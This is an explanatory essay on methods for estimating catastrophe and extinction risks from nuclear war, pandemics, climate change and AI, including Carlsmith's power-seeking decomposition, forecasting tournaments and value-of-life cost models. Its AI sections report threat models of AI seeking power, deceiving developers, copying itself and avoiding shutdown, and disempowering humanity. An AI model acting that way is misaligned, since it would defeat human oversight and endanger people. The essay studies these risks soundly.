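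For illustration, if the annual probability of a US–Russian exchange is 0.38% and half of such exchanges would kill more than 10% of humanity, the risk of a global catastrophe is 0.19% a year, or 17% over a century. If only one exchange in 20 would be that deadly, the risk over a century is about 2%. An estimate for extinction would need a much smaller fraction still. In the models, Australia could feed itself even in the worst case (before any refugees arrive), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

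### Pandemics and the power law

Pandemics happen often enough to study statistically, but the modern record contains no global catastrophe among them. Grey and Segerie put the death toll of the 1918 flu, the worst pandemic of the last century, at 50 to 100 million. That was roughly 3% to 6% of people then alive, too few to count as a global catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller pandemics to estimate the probability of larger ones.

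The usual tool is a *power law*, in which the frequency of events falls by a constant factor each time their size grows by a constant factor. If pandemics that kill at least a share x₀ of humanity happen r times a century, then those that kill at least x happen

r × (x / x₀)^(−α)

times a century. The exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. To estimate it from n past pandemics, one divides n by the sum of ln(xᵢ/x₀) over all of them. The standard error is about α/√n.

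Suppose that pandemics killing at least 0.1% of humanity happen twice a century. COVID-19, at about 0.25%, would be one of them. These are the expected numbers per century for two values of α:

| Share of humanity killed | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| at least 1% | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| at least 10% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The two columns differ by a factor of ten for a global catastrophe and about 30 for extinction. The data may not distinguish between them, because the best estimate from 16 pandemics is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.19, so both 0.5 and 1 are within two standard errors. The bottom row also depends on the power law continuing far beyond the data. There are good reasons to think it wouldn't, since people hide from a sufficiently deadly disease and some live on remote islands.

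In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to about four centuries of outbreaks. They put the annual chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at around 2%, and of one like the 1918 flu at 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. That sixfold range shows another weakness of the method, which is that the odds change over time. Antibiotics, air travel and larger cities have all altered them since 1600, so old outbreaks are not draws from the same distribution as the next one.

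The historical record is nearly useless for estimating the risk of engineered pandemics. Evolution does not select a virus for killing as many people as possible, and a virus that kills its hosts quickly may spread less. Someone designing a virus would not face the same limits. Todd imagines an attacker releasing ten diseases at once, each as infectious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, with three months before symptoms appear. No amount of influenza data could give the probability of such an attack.

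Past attacks are a closer comparison, but there are few of them. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses the record to estimate how likely it was that terrorists would carry out an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. For chemical and biological weapons together, the estimate is 2.3%, with a 90% range from 0% to 8.5%. The paper urges strong caution about applying such figures to the future. An attack on that scale kills about 3,000 people, so using these figures to estimate the risk of 800 million deaths requires an enormous extrapolation.

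Another method is to start from the number of potential attackers. Suppose 10,000 people could make a pandemic pathogen, one in 100,000 of them tries each year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The annual risk is then 0.1%. All three inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how the risk depends on each. If ten times as many people gained the ability, the risk would rise tenfold, even before any attack appeared in the historical record. Todd says a lone hobbyist can now do work that once took a state-of-the-art laboratory and 50 scientists, and he expects the tools to keep getting cheaper.

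The death toll given an outbreak has a simpler formula, which is the share of people infected times the share of infected people who die, plus any deaths from the disruption. If half of humanity caught a disease with 10% fatality, 5% of humanity would die, so even a virus ten times as lethal as Todd's figure for COVID-19 might not reach the 10% threshold by itself. It would have to infect nearly everyone or, as Todd fears, break supply chains and cause food shortages. The toll also depends heavily on the response. Todd cites a study in which smallpox spreads from ten people to as many as 2.2 million in 180 days and could kill 660,000, but only if the authorities are slow to vaccinate and quarantine.

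### Climate change: the warming and then the harm

Climate scientists can attach rough probabilities to levels of warming, but no one can do the equivalent for the other three risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. An estimator combines this with a guess about emissions to get a probability for each level of warming. The estimator then multiplies each probability by the chance that this much warming leads to the outcome of interest, and adds up the results.

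Here is what that looks like with invented numbers, for a global catastrophe:

| Warming by 2100 | Probability | Chance of catastrophe at that level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 3°C | 75% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 3–4°C | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| 4–6°C | 4.5% | 5% | 0.23% |
| over 6°C | 0.5% | 20% | 0.10% |

The total risk is 0.6%. Most of it comes from the middle of the table, and the most extreme warming contributes only a sixth because it is so improbable. The second column is partly based on physics, but the third is judgement.

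Todd would put low numbers in the third column. He considers 2–3°C of warming most likely, and says most of the Earth would stay habitable even at the 6°C reached in the IPCC's worst cases. At 5°C, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%, while maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%. Yields have grown by around 200% since 1961 despite the warming so far. He also argues that growth of 2.5% a year would make people six times richer in 75 years, and that losing 30% of that income to climate change would still leave them 4.2 times richer.

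These are averages, though, and a catastrophe would probably not come from average yields. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases, and that the IPCC has paid too little attention to warming above 3°C relative to its likelihood. They worry about famine, extreme weather, war and disease triggering one another, for example when harvests fail in several regions at once and governments respond by closing borders or fighting. If few people have studied such cascades, their absence from the IPCC's reports is weak evidence that they can't happen.

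Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied the same year, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that researchers already rely heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. This does not fully answer Kemp's point, because Burgess and his co-authors want lower probabilities for extreme warming, whereas Kemp and colleagues are mainly concerned with its consequences. Someone could accept both arguments and give the fourth row of the table a lower probability but a higher death toll.

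Multiplying every entry in the third column by five would raise the total to 3%, and existing studies give little basis for ruling out such a large increase. Todd's argument is stronger for extinction than for a global catastrophe, because a chain of famines and wars could kill 800 million people and still leave billions alive.

### AI: multiplying conditional steps

The standard approach for AI is to list what would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Each one has to be *conditional*, meaning that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened:

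P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He asked whether AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
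| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power is much harder than building ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, a number Carlsmith called unstable. Low and high inputs gave him anything from 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they are easy to update. Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives just under 10%.

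Newer decompositions cut the problem differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the probability p₁ that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing, and p₄ that, if they start out aligned, they go wrong later and cannot be corrected. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

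Setting all four inputs to 50% gives 19%. The paper also lists inputs that roughly reproduce the published guesses of well-known people, such as Elon Musk's 15% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95%. Because these inputs were chosen to match the guesses, they are not evidence for them.

The inputs still matter for deciding what to do. In the 50% case, cutting the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points lowers the total by only 1.25 points, because so much else can go wrong. In the Musk case (100%, 80%, 10% and 10%), the same cut nearly halves the total, from 15% to 8%. Two people with similar estimates of the overall risk could therefore disagree almost sixfold about the value of alignment research.

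Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a longer chain, in which an AI hazard has real effects, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and leaves no way to recover. They insist that each link needs its own evidence, and they give no probability. For instance, proof that AI systems can deceive their developers would be relevant to the early links but hardly at all to recovery.

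### How the number of steps changes the answer

Multiplying six steps at 60% each gives 4.7%, and six at 80% gives 26%. Most people would struggle to say whether a vague claim about the 2060s is 60% or 80% likely, yet the choice changes the result more than fivefold. Changing the number of steps has a similar effect. Halving it to three at 60% raises the result to 22%, and doubling it to twelve at 80% lowers the result to 7%.

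Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His example is Donald Trump, who won the 2016 Republican nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through to win it and put his chance at 2%, close to the 1.6% that a 50% chance at each stage would give.

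*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the main error in multiple-stage estimates is failing to condition on the earlier stages. If Trump had survived five stages, he would clearly have been a much stronger candidate than he looked in August, so his chance of surviving the sixth should have been well above 50%. People also hesitate to assign a stage a 97% probability even when the evidence supports it, and there may be ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage.

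One surprising nomination cannot show that Silver's 2% was wrong, since an event with a 2% chance should happen about once in 50 tries. Carlsmith knew of the objection and answered that a possible bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong. He also reworded his argument as three steps to see if the answer changed. With probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, it again came to about 5%. This is only mild reassurance, because he had already been thinking in terms of the six-step version for a long time.

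Combining separate routes to catastrophe can instead make an estimate too high. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. If an estimator gave each of these five routes an independent 5% probability out of caution, the combined probability would be 23%. Splitting them into ten routes at 5% each would raise it to 40% with no new evidence.

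### Counting the ways to survive

Another method is to estimate the chance that humanity survives. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. A scientific barrier could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI systems might have goals that leave humans alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success, given that the ones before it failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each the risk is 66%, and at 90% it is one in 10,000.

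The conditional probabilities are as easy to get wrong here as in a chain of disasters. For example, the world might be equally likely to be competent or reckless, with each safeguard failing 20% of the time in the competent world and 80% of the time in the reckless one. Each safeguard would then fail half the time on average, but all four would fail together 21% of the time, rather than the 6.25% expected if their failures were independent. A race between companies or countries could be a common cause of failure, since it would make both a ban and careful monitoring less likely. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) also warns about the limits of "linear" models of this kind.

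The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that an estimator who forgets a way to survive will overstate the risk. His example is a world with many powerful AI systems, none under human control, in which each one stops the others from taking over. Classifying this case as oversight would not help if nobody considered it when choosing the probability. Forgetting a disaster, by contrast, makes the risk look too small. Dung therefore proposes treating estimates from disaster stories as lower bounds and estimates from survival stories as upper bounds. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

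This works only if the individual probabilities are sound and both estimates are of the same risk. Carlsmith's original 5% and the 6.25% from four even chances are close, but they estimate different risks. Carlsmith's figure covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count a drastic, lasting fall in population as destruction. If the 6.25% were right for that whole period, the risk by 2070 could be almost any smaller number, including one below 5%.

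## Estimating probabilities from experts and forecasters

A stepwise estimate such as Carlsmith's relies on one person's judgement at every step. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect the judgements of many people, which at least shows how much they disagree.

Estimators usually ask two kinds of people. Domain experts study AI, nuclear weapons or disease for a living. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics up to about two years ahead. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to predictions about 2100.

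### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters both took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

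The institute, which studies methods of prediction, recruited 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. (A summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, because it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.) Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In later stages, the two groups debated each other. There were 59 questions, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

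Most tournaments pay people for accurate forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that this suits existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Nobody could collect a prize if humanity died out, either. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Closer predictions earn higher scores. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

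Here are the superforecasters' medians for each risk. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Cause | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
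| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, with medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Hadshar's table has no row for climate change.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors on remote islands, which a nuclear winter would not do. A donor who uses these figures has to choose between catastrophe and extinction as the outcome to compare before ranking the two risks.

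The separate extinction risks also add up to only 0.47%, less than half the 1% for any cause. The organisers asked for the total separately, and medians need not sum, but taking the total from one row and the parts from the others would introduce an error of about a factor of two. The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than the rest because they come from a single survey after the tournament, held separately because the funders worried that months of discussion about engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas.

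Participants who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' opinions, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This would be a good reason to favour low estimates if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting the future, and there is some evidence that they are over short periods. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which may only mean that they know each other well.

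### Why months of debate changed so little

The organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds, partly because of the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thought the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions, and he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

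The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intense debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of the concerned group's drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

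Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming does not explain it either, since the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave a 40% probability and the sceptics 30%.

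Participants also looked for a *crux*, a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change both sides' estimates. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would report that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

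Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In the tournament, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is weak evidence, though, because someone who thinks the danger starts only once AI surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

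### The forecasters' record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four questions on the subject, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Their worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

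The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

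Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That seriously limits what the record can show, because a rule of always predicting "no catastrophe" will have an excellent score until the first catastrophe. We can't use a test that this rule passes to identify who is good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

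For all of the risks, the institute also found no correlation between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about the long run. Their accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Waiting until 2100 would not do much to show which group is right either. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI until then, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity does survive, someone who began by thinking the groups equally likely to be right would favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

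Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on overall GDP and employment by now.

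A follow-up survey of the tournament's participants helps in judging how far this should raise an estimate of the risk. They estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

Someone who held both of the superforecasters' views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. This is only a rough guide, since a group's medians need not be consistent with each other. Given the last four years, 22.5% looks much too low. But even raising it to 100% would only bring the risk estimate to 1%, and the experts' estimate would still be six times higher. Correcting the forecasts of AI progress raises both estimates but leaves most of the disagreement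 unresolved.

### Newer figures for AI

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts and asks them about two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the experts' medians were:

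| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a single number, an estimator also has to assign a probability to each future. If rapid progress has probability p and everything else counts as slow, the risk by 2100 is 2% + 8% × p. That is 4% when p is 25% and 8% when p is 75%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, whose respondents were researchers who had published at AI conferences. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question set no deadline, and disempowerment might not kill anyone, so these figures can't be compared directly with the panel's.

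*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. For 18 of these risks, the average probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

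Most of that difference probably comes from differing definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. The tournament's threshold for deaths was about 800 times higher. As an illustration, if AI disasters followed the kind of power law that researchers fit to pandemics, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, raising the threshold 800-fold would make them between 28 and 800 times rarer. That would reduce 21.5% to between 0.03% and 0.8%, a range that includes the tournament's 0.35%.

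The definition may not explain the whole difference. The institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to just one of their 24 risks, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

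In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question as the human researchers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

The agreement among the models is not a sign of accuracy. They learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

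n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. Since they are partly repeating the human estimates, an estimator who already has those should give the models no extra weight.

By the same formula, eighty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are about as informative as five independent experts. Correlated errors also mean that narrow error bars can mislead. A reader of the tournament's results noted that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk spans only a factor of two. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the median superforecaster's opinion, but it doesn't account for mistakes that most superforecasters share.

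### How the question changes the answer

The researchers' survey used three versions of its extinction question. One covered future AI advances in general, another covered humans failing to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. This difference is small compared with the other disagreements in this field.

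In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the accompanying examples of very rare events caused the difference. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had either thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a thousandfold difference, and nobody had tested it on them. A simple precaution is to write every estimate both ways, so that an expert who gives 3% also considers whether 1 in 33 seems right, and a superforecaster who gives 0.38% considers about 1 in 260.

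Some answers are not probabilities of the event. The institute first reported that its panel gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* explains that the question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. A forecaster who is sure that 23% will choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one would answer 23%, but would think rapid progress very unlikely to be the majority verdict. The institute corrected its wording after readers complained. Using 23% as p in the formula above would also mistake this share for a probability.

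Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nearly the same question as the researchers' survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% band before the talk and 60–80% after, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, but people who go to a talk with that title are also not a random sample.

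Selection is harder to spot among experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction from AI is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates, but people who study the arguments may also become worried and then start going to meetups. Estimates also differ between communities of skilled forecasters. In the summer of 2022, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the risk of a global catastrophe at 30%, over three times the superforecasters' figure.

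### Mean or median

The AI researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. Which one should an estimator use?

Suppose nine people put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 70%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.9%. Some forecasters prefer to convert each answer to odds and take the geometric mean, which here gives 1.7%. This method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as some of the AI researchers did.

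The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be correct, because an expected-value calculation has to include the one-in-ten chance that the risk is 70%. But the mean also gives careless answers a lot of influence. In the 2025 accuracy study, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. This supports using the median for short-range questions, but is weaker support for using it on extinction, where a well-informed minority could be right and ignoring them would do great harm.

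### Choosing a range

A donor who wants the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 should first write down the event, the death toll and the deadline, then set aside any estimate that doesn't match all three. That excludes the AI researchers' 5%, which includes disempowerment, and the Delphi study's 21.5%. The remaining estimates are 2.13% and 12% from the tournament, and 2% to 10% from the 2026 panel.

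Next, the donor should adjust old figures for what has happened since. The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, and AI has advanced faster than either group expected, so the 2.13% is probably too low even by the superforecasters' reasoning. The panel's figures have to be combined with a probability of rapid progress, which gives 6% if that probability is 50%.

The ends of the range should come from groups that have studied the question and still disagree, not from the most extreme individuals. Here that suggests about 2% to 12%. A donor convinced by the concerned side of the 2023 debate should raise the top to at least 20%, which was that side's median for existential catastrophe alone. For nuclear war, the ends can come from different methods. The superforecasters' 4% lies within the earlier range of 2% to 17%, which is based on the yearly risk of a US–Russian exchange.

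To get a single figure, the donor can average the two ends of the range, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Equal weights on 2% and 12% give 7%. The geometric mean, which people often use for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, gives 4.9%, which would understate the expected harm if the two ends were equally likely to be right.

Finally, the donor should run the whole comparison at 2%, 7% and 12%. If the best use of the money is the same each time, the donor doesn't need to narrow the range further. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters differed almost eightfold on the chance of extinction from AI, but both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

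## Turning a probability into an amount of harm

A donor who has settled on a probability still has to decide how bad the event would be. The simplest way is to count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, so a 0.01% chance of extinction means 820,000 expected deaths.

If that basis point costs $2.5 billion, each expected life costs about $3,000, which is Todd's figure for saving a child from malaria. The programmes GiveWell funded in 2025 averaged closer to $5,000 per life, which raises the break-even price to $4.1 billion. A donor who can buy a basis point for less than that saves more lives in expectation than by giving the same amount to those programmes.

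This count ignores how many years each person had left to live. Malaria medicine mostly saves small children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while extinction would kill people of every age. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) subtracts the world's mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 and gets 32.5 lost years per person. This is a little low, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. At 32.5 years per person, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves an expected 27 million or so years of life. That reduction is worth $2.7 billion at $100 per year, the standard Coefficient Giving sets for its health grants.

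The amount of harm also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. A malaria grant saves lives within a year or two. Lowering the risk of extinction in 2090 does little for people alive today, because most of them will have died of other causes by then.

The biggest omission is usually deaths from catastrophes that humanity survives. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 0.8% chance of causing a global catastrophe, which kills at least 10% of humanity. Extinction accounts for 820,000 expected deaths, while catastrophes short of extinction account for about 6.5 million, even if each kills only 10%. An estimate that counts only extinction would leave out almost nine-tenths of the expected deaths.

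### What people pay for safety

Governments put a price on the risk of death using the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys, or from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

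In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this to events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than 10% of humanity. They propose that the US spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures such as vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect this to cut the risk of such a catastrophe over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

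A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, the programme would save about 181,500 of them in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the range, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate American regulators use, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who were alive in 2025.

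These inputs are cautious, except perhaps the ten-basis-point reduction in risk, which rests on judgement. The programme would break even with a reduction of about six basis points. Shulman and Thornley start from a 1.85% risk per decade, derived from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the programme needs to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the true risk were 0.2% per decade, it would have to remove nearly a third. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, which depends on the disputed forecasts of famine.

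The pandemic measures have a firmer justification, because it doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion by one estimate. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting that to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same value of life to find the best level of spending on a single risk. The starting point of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, is that someone who values their life at $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. How much of it to spend depends on what the money achieves, and these are the inputs:

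| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from AI with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones gives future generations no weight in the baseline. With these inputs, spending Y years' worth of GDP leaves a risk of

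1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^Y).

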